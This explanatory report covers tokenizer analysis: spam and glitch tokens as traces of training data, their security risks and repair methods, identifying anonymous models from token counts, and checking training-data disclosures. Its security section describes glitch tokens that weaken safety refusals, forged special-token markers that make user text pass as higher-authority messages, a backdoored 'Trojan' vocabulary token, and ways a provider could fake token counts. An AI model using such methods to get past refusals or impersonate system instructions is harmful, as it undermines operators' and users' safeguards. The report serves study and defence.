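With these precautions, recognition is good evidence that the token appeared somewhere in training, but it doesn't show at which stage. The phrase could have been in the pretraining corpus, in the later training for conversation, or in text that another model wrote.

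A model may have seen a token without learning what it means, so Finke's inference that unrecognised tokens were unlikely to have been in the training data is much weaker than the inference that recognised tokens were in it. For example, OpenAI gives a single description of the training data for its two gpt-oss models, yet the smaller one recognised the name of an adult website and a phrase for an official lottery site in all four attempts, while the larger one failed on both every time. If the two models did train on the same text, the larger one must have seen both phrases. Four attempts are also too few to establish that a model can't recognise a token, since a model that succeeds half the time will fail all four one time in sixteen.

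The results can't be used to estimate how much spam was in the training data, because Finke chose the tokens with the longest embeddings. If length reflects some exposure in training, these were the tokens the models were most likely to have learned.

### Did the phrases come from GitHub?

Finke describes the result as strong evidence that the models "were trained on phrases from adult websites". The phrases also appear in spam on hacked pages, in moderators' lists of blocked words, and in the advertising that pirates insert into film subtitles. Some, such as "free video watching", could occur in ordinary text. Finke's claim therefore does not imply that OpenAI collected the websites themselves.

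Finke looked for a source of the phrases by searching GitHub, a code-sharing site that also hosts spam pages and lists of blocked words. Phrases with more search hits tended to get more correct answers from the models, with a rank correlation of 0.448. A value of 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. With only about 50 tokens, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.65.

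Even a precise correlation would not identify GitHub as the source. A phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common on the rest of the web too, so a model trained on other websites could produce the same pattern. For this reason, Finke calls the result only weak evidence that some of the training data came from GitHub. OpenAI says the gpt-oss data focused on science, coding and general knowledge, so GitHub already seemed a likely source before the experiment.

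A better test would count the same phrases in a general web crawl and check whether GitHub hits still predict the models' answers among phrases equally common elsewhere. Phrases that appear only on GitHub would be even more useful, but there are probably few of them among advertising slogans copied across thousands of sites.

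## How serious are the security risks, and can faulty tokens be repaired?

Faulty tokens pose three risks. A model may fail because a document or code file happens to contain one. An attacker may use one to disrupt an application. A faulty token may also weaken a model's safety training, so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The evidence is clearest for accidental failures and hardest to interpret for weakened safety.

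### Accidental failures

In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but describes "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. Strings like this can appear in product names, database fields and code. If a model miscopies a database key, the next program may fetch the wrong record.

The team tested how often this happens, using 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five open models. The models had to answer questions about things whose names contained the tokens (44 per cent correct), copy sentences exactly (40 per cent) and complete code that used the tokens in names (53 per cent). For 71 per cent of the tokens, the model failed at least one task. The team did not run these tasks with ordinary tokens, so the models may have made some of these mistakes anyway. But when the team split the same strings into other tokens,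 average accuracy rose from 45 to 68 per cent, so the tokens themselves caused many of the failures.

Such tokens are rare in ordinary text. Across four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, 1.9 per cent of the items contained one, though the share was 7.6 per cent for coding. Over ten models, the team could repair the token in 489 of more than 31,000 cases, and the repair changed seven results, improving five and worsening two. Log files and scraped web pages probably contain more odd strings than these carefully written test questions.

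### Deliberate disruption

An attacker could put a faulty token in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. Land and Bartolo warn in *Fishing for Magikarp* that this matters more as models retrieve and process outside data. They found a rare character in GPT-4o's vocabulary that apparently made the model end its output. A character like that in one product review might cut short a summary of all the reviews.

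One person's text can also add tokens to a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo used the public tokenizer data of the code model StarCoder2 to trace several of its long under-trained tokens to a single document, which repeated one very long variable name. The document's author probably didn't intend this, but someone else could do the same on purpose. The attacker would have to get the text into the tokenizer corpus and hope that the string stayed rare in the pretraining corpus.

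### Weakened safety behaviour

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but nearly all the training examples consist of familiar tokens. A harmful request that contains an under-trained token is unlike those examples, so the model may not refuse it.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues gave three open models 1,000 harmful requests each, with a randomly chosen glitch token in every request. Another AI model judged an average of 23.4 per cent of the answers unsafe: 30.9 per cent for Mistral 7B, 22.1 for Qwen3.8 and 17.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. After the team repaired the tokens with GlitchPatch, the average fell to 6.1 per cent.

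The paper does not give the rate for the same requests without the token, so the 23.4 per cent figure does not isolate the token's effect. The comparison with the repaired requests is more informative, because the text is identical and only its division into tokens differs, so the 17-point drop must come from that division. The extra splitting could have made the models more cautious whether or not the original token was faulty. That seems unlikely, because *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which unusual splits helped harmful requests get past safety training. Splitting ordinary tokens in the same requests would test this possibility directly.

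The drop is more certain than the low rates measured after repair. The judging model agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled answers, so its errors could be as large as the 6.1 per cent rate that remained.

The rate of unsafe answers also depends heavily on the test. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, reported an average rate of 96.36 per cent before repair and 2.87 per cent after it, using a different repair method. It also reported that glitch tokens could cause unsafe answers in models with other tokenizers. Those tokenizers would usually split a glitch token's text into several pieces, so a single under-trained embedding can't be the whole explanation. The strange text itself may have some effect, which makes a comparison without it even more necessary. The team reported its findings to nine providers, including OpenAI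 and Anthropic.

### When user text becomes a special token

Users can also cause trouble with tokens that a model has learned very well. In open models, anyone can look up the text of the special tokens that mark where each message starts and who wrote it. If that text appears in a user's message or a web page, the tokenizer may convert it into the real marker's ID. The model then receives the same ID that the application would have sent, and may treat the words that follow as coming from someone with more authority. Unlike the faults caused by under-trained tokens, this attack works because the model learned to follow the marker during training.

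In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 chat tokenizers from popular open models, and all of them converted typed markers in this way. The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat markers as ordinary text. With the setting on, 56.6 per cent still converted at least one marker, because the setting covers only tokens that the developer registered as special. Developers often don't register the markers for tool calls and reasoning, which AI agents depend on. Zhan and colleagues found a similar gap in 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations.

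Zhan and colleagues also measured how much the ID matters when the text stays the same. Splitting forged markers into ordinary tokens made the attacks succeed 39 to 66 percentage points less often in three of four model families. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the markers from their text. *Token Injection*, a 2025 conference talk, showed that special tokens could also crash several widely used programs for running models.

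Input cleaning prevents the conversion by deleting, masking or altering the markers before the text reaches the tokenizer. This can destroy content the user needs, such as the strings in a programmer's question about chat formats. Yang and colleagues tested models on 200 tasks about text that contained markers. Accuracy was 2 per cent when they deleted the markers and 23 to 24 per cent when they masked or altered them. Their method leaves the text unchanged but encodes it with a copy of the tokenizer that has no link from a marker's text to its ID. The application inserts the real markers separately by ID. This raised accuracy to 60 per cent and had almost no effect on ordinary tasks.

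Neither approach stops an attacker from hiding instructions in plain language. Such instructions worked about 62 per cent of the time with or without protection, so attackers often don't need special tokens. The protection helps more when the application has told the model to treat the user's text only as data. In that case, the new method cut the success rate of forged messages against Llama 3.1 8B from 98 per cent to 50 per cent.

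### How the repairs work

GlitchPatch replaces a faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. If a model never learned "zq" but knows "z" and "q" from other words, it can read the username as two tokens. The best split differs from token to token, so the program tries up to eight for each. A split must first pass three basic tests. The program then scores it on twelve more prompts:

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

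N_fix is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, N_reg is the number of successful prompts that now fail, m₊ is the number that succeeded before, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the original token succeeded on four prompts. A split that fixes seven failed prompts, breaks one successful prompt and adds one token scores 0.08. A split that fixes five, breaks none and adds two tokens scores 0.41, so the program ranks it higher. The highest-scoring split must pass four more prompts before the program adds it to a list of replacements.

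When the model is in use, the software only has to look up each token in that list, and it leaves unlisted tokens unchanged. Some tokens have no alternative split, including 5 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8. The developer must rebuild the list whenever the model's weights change, for example after further training. Rebuilding it took between 20 minutes and two hours on eight graphics processors.

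GlitchProber, the detection tool by Zhang and colleagues, can also repair tokens by adjusting the model's activations. It records which of the model's neurons, its basic calculating units, are active for more than 99 per cent of normal tokens and which are active for none. When a glitch token appears, the tool raises the values of the first group and lowers those of the second. In the developers' 2024 tests, this repaired half of the glitch tokens in five models but also lowered ordinary performance. One model's score on exam questions fell from 45.3 to 41.7 per cent, and the share of coding tasks it solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9 to 10.3 per cent. Retraining the model on 3,000 repetition exercises instead reduced its exam score much further, to 22.9 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

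Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, instead add small modules to some of the later layers. Each module changes one of the model's tables of weights, W:

W′ = W + λ (α / r) AB

Training adjusts two narrow tables, A and B, while W stays fixed. The rank r, here 4, sets how narrow they are, and α / r is a scaling factor. If W had 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it would contain about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together would contain 32,768. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so prompts without one use the original model.

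Fan and colleagues repaired an average of 87 per cent of the faulty tokens across five models. Scores on exam questions and mathematics hardly changed, and generation slowed from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens a second. However, the training examples used the same prompt wording as the test that identified the tokens, so some of the success may not carry over to other tasks.

Tang and colleagues compared these methods with GlitchPatch and with GlitchEdit, which mixes a faulty token's embedding with those of normal tokens. The table averages repairs and delay over ten models, and unsafe answers over the three models in the safety test.

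| Method | What it changes | Tokens repaired (%) | Added delay (%) | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | – | – | 23.4 |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6 | 9.2 | 21.2 |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4 | 0 | 8.8 |
| GlitchCleaner | Added modules | 70.7 | 1.0 | 15.6 |
| GlitchPatch | Splitting of the text | 85.1 | under 0.1 | 6.1 |

GlitchPatch did best on repairs and safety, though its own developers ran the comparison. All four methods had little effect on general ability in that comparison. The three older methods lowered the average score on standard tests by 0.04 to 0.18 points, and GlitchPatch changed it by no more than 0.025. GlitchEdit repaired fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but left fewer unsafe answers, so success at copying and spelling doesn't reliably predict safety.

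### Is prevention better?

Developers can avoid many faulty tokens by cleaning the model's training data and then building the tokenizer from it. GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, which GPT-NeoX's developers built from the collection they used to train their model. OLMo's developers trained on different text. In Land and Bartolo's tests, GPT-NeoX failed on 10 of its 993 most suspicious tokens and OLMo on 178. Likewise, GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, failed on 200 of 999, while the largest GPT-2 failed on 67.

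These models differ in more than their training text. Gemma 2B failed on 3,161 suspicious tokens and Gemma 7B on 800, though they share a vocabulary and a developer. Still, the advantage of matching data is large and fits the known cause of the problem. Even with matching data, some faulty tokens remain, mostly fragments of longer words.

Land and Bartolo also recommend handling details such as line breaks the same way in both corpora and in users' messages, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. They suggest limiting how much a single document can add to the pair counts, which would prevent cases like the one in StarCoder2.

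Pruning unused entries works best before training, because the model then learns with the smaller vocabulary from the start. Tong and colleagues tested deleting rare tokens as a privacy defence and found that it reduced efficiency only slightly. To prevent glitch tokens, the developer would have to count how often each token appears in the pretraining corpus, not the tokenizer corpus.

Removing merges from a finished model's tokenizer can do more harm than good. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that created Qwen3.8's glitch tokens, 41 per cent of those tokens began to work, but 6.5 per cent of the normal tokens stopped working. There are many more normal tokens, so the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9 to 12.7 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 17.2 to 18.9 per cent. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the faulty token "rastructure", for example, so without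 that merge it splits the word into three pieces that the model handles badly. GlitchPatch avoids this problem by making its replacements after the tokenizer has finished merging.

### How well does a vocabulary scan predict faults?

As the test on OLMo showed, a scan of the embeddings finds most of the tokens a model cannot repeat, but it also flags many that work. Prompting the model with each flagged token removes these false alarms, but even a confirmed fault may not matter in use. In Tang and colleagues' practical tasks, 29 per cent of the confirmed glitch tokens caused no failure. A scan is therefore useful for choosing which strings to test, but it can't predict how often an application will fail.

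Ready-made lists of faulty tokens are less useful because each vocabulary has its own. The security scanner garak includes a repetition test with many of the strings that Rumbelow and Watkins found in GPT-2's vocabulary. Newer tokenizers usually split these strings into ordinary tokens, so a model can pass the test and still have other faulty tokens.

Some faults leave no visible sign in the embeddings. Wu and colleagues point out that methods based on known patterns can miss faulty tokens that don't fit those patterns. Land and Bartolo's program also skips tokens that hold only part of a character, because it cannot put them in a prompt by themselves. A scan for under-trained tokens doesn't detect forged special tokens either, since the model has learned those well.

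A scan of one model also cannot show what a token will do in another. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* describes an attack on developers who transfer tokens between models. The attacker prepares a token that has almost no effect in the first model but disrupts the second model's output after the transfer. Checks for unusual embeddings did not detect the token, and the fault persisted after further training. Developers who combine models this way therefore have to test the combined model's output as well as scan each original model's vocabulary.

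## Can a tokenizer identify an anonymous model?

Developers sometimes test a new model in public under a codename. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counted 20 such releases by nine developers in 2025 and 2026. Customers may want to know who made a model before they send it private data, but asking the model is unreliable. *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?* (Świstak, 2026), a Polish guide to recognising models, shows Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 calling itself Claude, and Claude Sonnet 5 calling itself "Super-LLM" when instructed to.

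A tokenizer is harder to disguise. Developers tend to keep the same one for years, and most services report how many tokens each message used, because customers pay by the token.

### Subtracting token counts

The reported token count includes text the customer never sees, such as the provider's instructions to the model. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a blog post, explains how to subtract this part. Suppose the message "Hello" counts as 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" as 2,018. The hidden text is the same both times, so the extra word takes four tokens, which rules out any tokenizer with a single token for it. The investigator repeats this with other strings and compares the counts with those from public tokenizers, which run on an ordinary computer.

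Pony Alpha, an anonymous model, appeared in February 2026 on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. The post compares its token counts for 17 strings with those from four vocabularies, including that of GLM-4, an older model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The table shows some of the counts.

| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
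|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The digits 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| A two-word Russian greeting | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Two of GLM's special tokens | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Strings matched, out of 17 | – | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Six of the 17 strings couldn't distinguish the four vocabularies because all four gave the right count. On the other eleven, GLM-4's vocabulary matched ten times and no other matched more than five times. Common English hardly distinguishes modern tokenizers, so a good test uses numbers, rare symbols, code and several languages. Special tokens are especially useful if the service converts typed markers into actual special tokens, because each developer has its own set. The emoji mismatch suggested a slightly updated GLM vocabulary,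 and Pony Alpha did turn out to be GLM-5.

Such strings are not hard to find, because commercial vocabularies differ as widely as Tong and colleagues found.

### The case of Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. It was free, accepted images and video, and came from a provider that had "chosen to remain anonymous". Users tried about 300 times to get it to reveal its identity and never got a credible answer.

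Its token counts were more informative. Xi reports that an outside tester, Shrey, sent more than 600 requests, compared token counts on 44 strings, and concluded from these and other tests that the model belonged to the GLM-5 generation. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) summarises, but did not recheck, another set of tests in which the model matched GLM-5.3 on all 50 strings and the next closest candidate, Xiaomi's MiMo, on 18.

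Xi used a different subtraction, which doesn't require a copy of the candidate's tokenizer. The investigator sends the same prompt to the anonymous service and to a known one, then subtracts one count from the other. If both use the same tokenizer, the prompt takes n tokens on each. With h₁ and h₂ hidden tokens on the two services, the difference is

(h₁ + n) − (h₂ + n) = h₁ − h₂

On 23 August Xi found that the token counts for Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 differed by 75 for every prompt, however long. Three days later Zhipu announced that Ox Alpha was its new model GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). Xi then compared the earlier counts with those of GLM-5.3-Flash.

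| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The 75 extra tokens were probably hidden instructions, perhaps including one to use only the codename. After the announcement, the public version named its maker when asked.

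Short prompts alone would have misled Xi. Step-3.7-Flash, an unrelated model, also differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens on three short questions. Over 20 prompts, however, the difference ranged from 69 to 77. Two tokenizers can easily split a short question into the same number of pieces by chance. A constant difference over long texts in two languages could in theory be a coincidence too, but none of the unrelated models Xi tested produced one.

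Ox Alpha is the only model Xi fully tested while its identity was unknown. Xi kept dated measurements but did not publish a prediction before the announcement, so the case is weaker evidence for the method than a public forecast would have been.

### What a matching vocabulary leaves open

The difference from GLM-5.2 was also a constant 75 tokens, so the counts could not show which GLM model was running. The two models share a vocabulary even though, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion and a substantially different design.

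To narrow down the version, Xi searched OpenRouter's catalogue of 422 models for those that matched Ox Alpha's published specifications. Filtering by context window left 48 models, adding maximum answer length left six, and adding reasoning settings left three: Ox Alpha itself and two listings for GLM-5.3. Xi reports that a final filter for image and video input left one model. That model must have been Ox Alpha itself, because GLM-5.3 accepted only text, so the final filter didn't help identify it. The search correctly linked Ox Alpha to the GLM-5.3 line but didn't identify it as the unreleased Flash version.

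A shared vocabulary doesn't identify the maker either. Anyone can build a new model on a published tokenizer, as Meta did when it reused OpenAI's merges for Llama 3. And a company can download another developer's open model, train it further and offer it under a new name.

Evidence from the servers helped with the separate question of who was running Ox Alpha. According to Tabbit's summary, Ox Alpha's error messages matched those of Zhipu's public GLM-5.3 service byte for byte, including internal codes. A company running downloaded weights would normally use its own server software, so the match suggested that Ox Alpha ran on Zhipu's systems. It did not prove that Zhipu was the operator, because a reseller that forwarded every request to Zhipu might have passed on the same errors. Ox Alpha also used the same number of tokens as a Zhipu vision model for each of four video clips, which suggested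 that the two processed video in the same way.

Only the company's announcement settled who had developed the model. Zhipu also said, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), that Chinese-made chips had handled all the test requests, which nobody could have worked out from token counts.

### Glitch tokens as a second test

Glitch tokens may help distinguish two candidate models that share a vocabulary. Most glitch tokens result from too little training on those tokens, so models trained on different text should fail on different ones. *LLMmap* (2024), a study of how to identify models from their answers, proposed such tokens as test questions but left them out of its tool because their reliability was unclear.

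A customer who pays for model A may suspect that the service runs model B, which has the same tokenizer. To check, the customer first tests trusted copies of both models and selects 20 tokens that only A can repeat and 20 that only B can repeat. If the service fails on most of A's tokens and repeats most of B's, the suspicion is probably right. Failures can depend on the prompt and on chance, so the customer should use the same wording each time and try each token several times.

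Models with the same vocabulary differ enough for this to work. In Finke's test, for example, GPT-5 mini failed on many more of the spam tokens than GPT-5. But Li and colleagues showed with two Llama 2 models that such differences need not come from the training data, so a different set of failures is evidence of a different model, not of different training text. Further training could also change which tokens a model fails on, so the trusted copy has to be the same version.

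Glitch tokens can also reveal a change of vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo used Claude 2's public tokenizer to find long tokens that were probably under-trained because they were contained in even longer ones. Some caused faults in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which has a new tokenizer. Similar prompts led Mistral's closed "large" model to write the names of two special tokens, both of which later appeared in the published tokenizer of another Mistral model.

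These cases involved models whose makers were known. Nobody seems to have used glitch tokens to expose a service that was passing off one model as another.

### Services suspected of swapping models

Some providers do serve a different model from the one they advertise. Świstak describes news from September 2026 that some Chinese providers had redirected users of their own models to Anthropic's without the users or Anthropic knowing. Xi cites an audit of unofficial resellers that advertised well-known models, in which 45.83 per cent of identity checks failed.

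Those checks used LLMmap, which compares a model's answers to eight questions with those of known models. Answers can vary for innocent reasons. When Xi sent the questions to two GLM models three times each, the wording changed between attempts in 14 of 16 cases. A failed check justifies investigating a reseller but doesn't prove fraud.

Token counts vary much less. In one of Xi's experiments, a service that claimed to run GLM-5.3 secretly switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Before the switch, its counts matched the genuine model's on all five prompts. Afterwards, they ranged from 7 tokens fewer to 23 more. But a dishonest reseller might substitute a cheaper model from the same family, such as GPT-5 mini for GPT-5. Both use o200k, so the counts for the customer's text would not change.

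Tests of behaviour can fill this gap. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers to requests such as "name a random number". *Forty Questions* (2026) uses one-word answers that most other models don't give. If a model names "petrichor" as a smell when others name "lavender", it will probably do so again. Of the 96 services tested, 92 were running the model they claimed and one was running a substitute. Another was probably running the right model with different reasoning settings, and two remained unresolved. The failure rate was far lower than in the audit of resellers, but the two studies used different tests and services, so neither shows how common substitution is overall.

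### Reconstructing Claude's vocabularies

These comparisons work even if a model's vocabulary is private, since Anthropic's free token-counting service provides the reference counts. Outsiders can also use those counts to reconstruct much of the vocabulary.

*ctok* does this one piece at a time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the service reports 12 tokens for the message "the". Eleven belong to a frame that surrounds every message, so "the" is a single token. The frame's size differs between versions, so it must be subtracted before counts are compared. For example, the message "hello, world" counts as 10 tokens for both Claude 3 and Opus 4.8. Claude 3 has a frame of seven tokens and splits the text into three, while Opus 4.8 has a frame of six and splits the text into four because its vocabulary no longer has a single token for "hello".

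The program predicts the count for a longer text by finding the smallest number of known pieces that cover it. A false entry in the list would make some predictions too low, and a missing entry would make some too high. No prediction was too low across more than two million texts per vocabulary. Among 962,054 texts in 350 languages, one prediction was wrong for the older vocabulary and none for the newer. Those texts had helped to build the lists, so the perfect scores on separate test documents are better evidence of accuracy.

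The reconstruction still has gaps. If a word counts as two tokens, several ways of dividing it may fit. Finding the actual division requires a method like Rando and Tramèr's, which used Claude 3's streamed answers. The list can also contain only pieces that someone thought to test. Glitch tokens and the names of obscure websites are the most useful strings for investigating training data, but they are among those testers are least likely to try. Somide argues that publishing counts without the vocabulary makes an independent audit impossible. This largely holds for rare tokens, but counts are enough to measure language coverage.

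### How a provider could defeat these tests

The simplest defence is to stop reporting token counts. Xi could get no usable counts from Big Pickle, an anonymous model on the coding service OpenCode Zen. Its published context window was consistent with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, so Xi guessed that it was one of them, with low to medium confidence. The model was still anonymous in late August 2026, more than nine months after its release. A provider that charges by the token would find it harder to withhold counts, because customers expect to be able to check their bills.

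Hiding the token counts doesn't completely hide the vocabulary. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recovered all of GPT-2's tokens by exploiting its context window of 1,024 tokens. Each prompt states a favourite colour, repeats a test string 768 times, and then asks for the colour. If the string is one token, the colour is still within the window and the model can answer. If it is two, the repetitions take up 1,536 tokens and push the colour out. Recovering the entire vocabulary took about 820 million queries, which would be far too many for a commercial service. Telling a few known vocabularies apart requires testing far fewer strings, though the long windows of current models would still make each query expensive.

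A provider could also add a random number of tokens to each count, or round the counts. An investigator can average out random additions by repeating the query, and can overcome rounding by repeating the test word many times in one message. A hundred copies of "elephant" would add about 100 tokens with a vocabulary that has the word as a single token, and about 400 with one that splits it into four.

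False counts are a more serious problem. In another experiment, Xi set up a service that ran a Kimi model but reported GLM-5.3's count for every prompt. The counts always matched those of the real GLM-5.3, so the service passed the token test. Xi's procedure flagged it only because the model's output still identified it as Kimi, and a hidden instruction could have prevented that. Faking the counts is easy when the imitated model's tokenizer is public, since the provider only has to run it on each message and report the result.

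Glitch tokens would still expose this trick, because the Kimi model would keep failing on its own faulty tokens. The provider could prevent this by repairing those tokens with a method such as GlitchPatch, or by rejecting messages that contain them. Disguising the model's ordinary one-word answers would be harder, because the provider would have to change how the model responds to harmless questions.

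## Could an auditor check a developer's data disclosure with a tokenizer?

Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about the text their models learned from. Outsiders have few ways to check these disclosures. A public tokenizer is one, but it holds traces only of the text used to train the tokenizer, while both laws are mainly about the data used to train the model.

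### What must developers disclose?

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of the models' training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form. Providers first describe the languages and types of content in their data, such as fiction or source code, and choose one of three size bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

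Providers must then name every public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data they used for a given medium, such as text or images. They must also list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. For data licensed from rights holders, they only have to state that they have such licences and which media these cover. The last part of the form covers how they respected website owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The form doesn't require the exact mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

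The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it will not investigate whether the provider trained on a particular work.

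In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five of the required summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider, and graded them with a checklist of 242 criteria. A reader can judge whether a summary is clear or complete by reading it, but needs independent evidence to judge whether it is accurate.

California's law, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers must post a summary on twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The section doesn't require developers to say which languages the data contain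 or in what proportions, and it sets no penalty of its own. The National Law Review notes that "train" in this law includes testing, validating and fine-tuning.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). On 18 November, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The law therefore still applies. CAIDP, which supports the law, lists OpenAI and Anthropic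 among the companies working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

### Which items could a tokenizer test?

| Item | Required by | What a tokenizer could test |
|---|---|---|
| Main languages | EU | Whether the summary omits a large language |
| Types of text | EU, California | Code well, books poorly |
| Large datasets or their sources | EU, California | Sources with many unusual strings |
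| Most-scraped domains | EU | Very large sites only |
| Amount of data | EU, California | Almost nothing |
| Dates of collection | EU, California | Only whether a token is newer than the stated end date |
| Licences and copyright | EU (in part), California | Nothing |
| Personal information | California | Almost nothing, apart from a few usernames |
| Synthetic data and later training | EU, California | Nothing |
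| Single works | Neither | Almost nothing |

The list of languages in a developer's disclosure is the best candidate for checking with a tokenizer. Meta reported that the Wikipedia text for its first Llama model covered 20 languages, all in the Latin or Cyrillic script. Hayase and colleagues estimated that these languages and code together made up 95.7 per cent of the tokenizer corpus, with 0.0 per cent for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. If Meta had claimed to use only English, the tokenizer would have been strong evidence against that claim. Accusing a developer of listing a language it hardly used is riskier, because the method also gave 0.0 per cent for Hungarian in GPT-4o's corpus, and that figure is probably wrong.

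The linear program's precision is of little use here, because neither law requires developers to publish the shares of each kind of data. An auditor could use the estimate of 63 per cent code for GPT-3.5 to challenge a summary that left out source code, but a summary that only mentioned code would satisfy the form whether the true share was 5 or 60 per cent.

Claims about sources are hard to disprove with a tokenizer. Suppose a vocabulary contains several Reddit usernames, but the provider's list of scraped domains leaves out Reddit. The list covers only pages that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. If the text came from Common Crawl, the provider reports it as a public dataset, and if Reddit licensed the text to the provider, the provider doesn't have to name Reddit. Reddit could also fall outside the top 10 per cent of scraped domains. An auditor would have to rule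 out all of these possibilities before calling the list false, even if the membership test was correct.

A website owner could test a provider's statement about opt-outs more directly by putting a random string, called a canary, only on pages that the owner has told crawlers to avoid. If the string later became a token, the provider or one of its suppliers probably ignored the instruction, unless somebody had copied the page elsewhere. The string might need far more copies to become a token than the 40 that worked in Tong and colleagues' experiment.

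The size bands also depend on the tokenizer, because the form counts text in tokens. Anthropic warned that its new vocabulary could raise token counts by a factor of up to 1.35. After such a change, a corpus of 8 trillion tokens could count as 10.8 trillion and move up a band, even though the text was the same. Providers can explain on the form how they counted, but they don't have to. An auditor can use a tokenizer to convert one count into another, but not to determine how much text the provider had.

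Tong and colleagues present the token " davidjl" as a case of privacy infringement, since it comes from one Reddit user's name. Such a token could contradict a claim that the data held no account names. But most names, addresses and telephone numbers are far too rare to become tokens, so their absence from the vocabulary doesn't show that they were absent from the data. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before fine-tuning or training on users' conversations, so it doesn't reflect the data used in those stages.

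### How different can the two corpora be?

The strongest objection to a tokenizer audit is that a developer can build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. The table shows how large the difference can be by comparing Meta's account of Llama's pretraining corpus with Hayase and colleagues' estimates for its tokenizer corpus.

| Source | Reported for the model (%) | Estimated for the tokenizer (%) |
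|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82.0 | 11.3 (English only) |
| Books | 4.5 | 23.1 |
| Code | 4.5 | 19.2 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5 | 6.7 (English only) |
| Scientific papers | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | 2.0 | No separate estimate |
| Text in other languages | Included above | 31.7 |

The web figures aren't directly comparable, because Meta's includes other languages. But even if all the non-English text in the tokenizer corpus came from web pages, they would make up only 43 per cent of the corpus, about half the share Meta reported.

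The linear program may overestimate books, as it seems to have done for other tokenizers, but that wouldn't easily explain why code and scientific papers also have three to four times their reported shares. A simpler explanation is that Meta took more equal amounts from each source when it built the tokenizer, so that web text didn't dominate. This would fit Tong and colleagues' description of the tokenizer corpus as Llama's pretraining data, since the corpus could come entirely from that data but in very different proportions.

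Luo and colleagues tested the model's own output, and the results supported Meta's account. So an auditor who accused Meta of using five times as many books as it disclosed would probably have been wrong.

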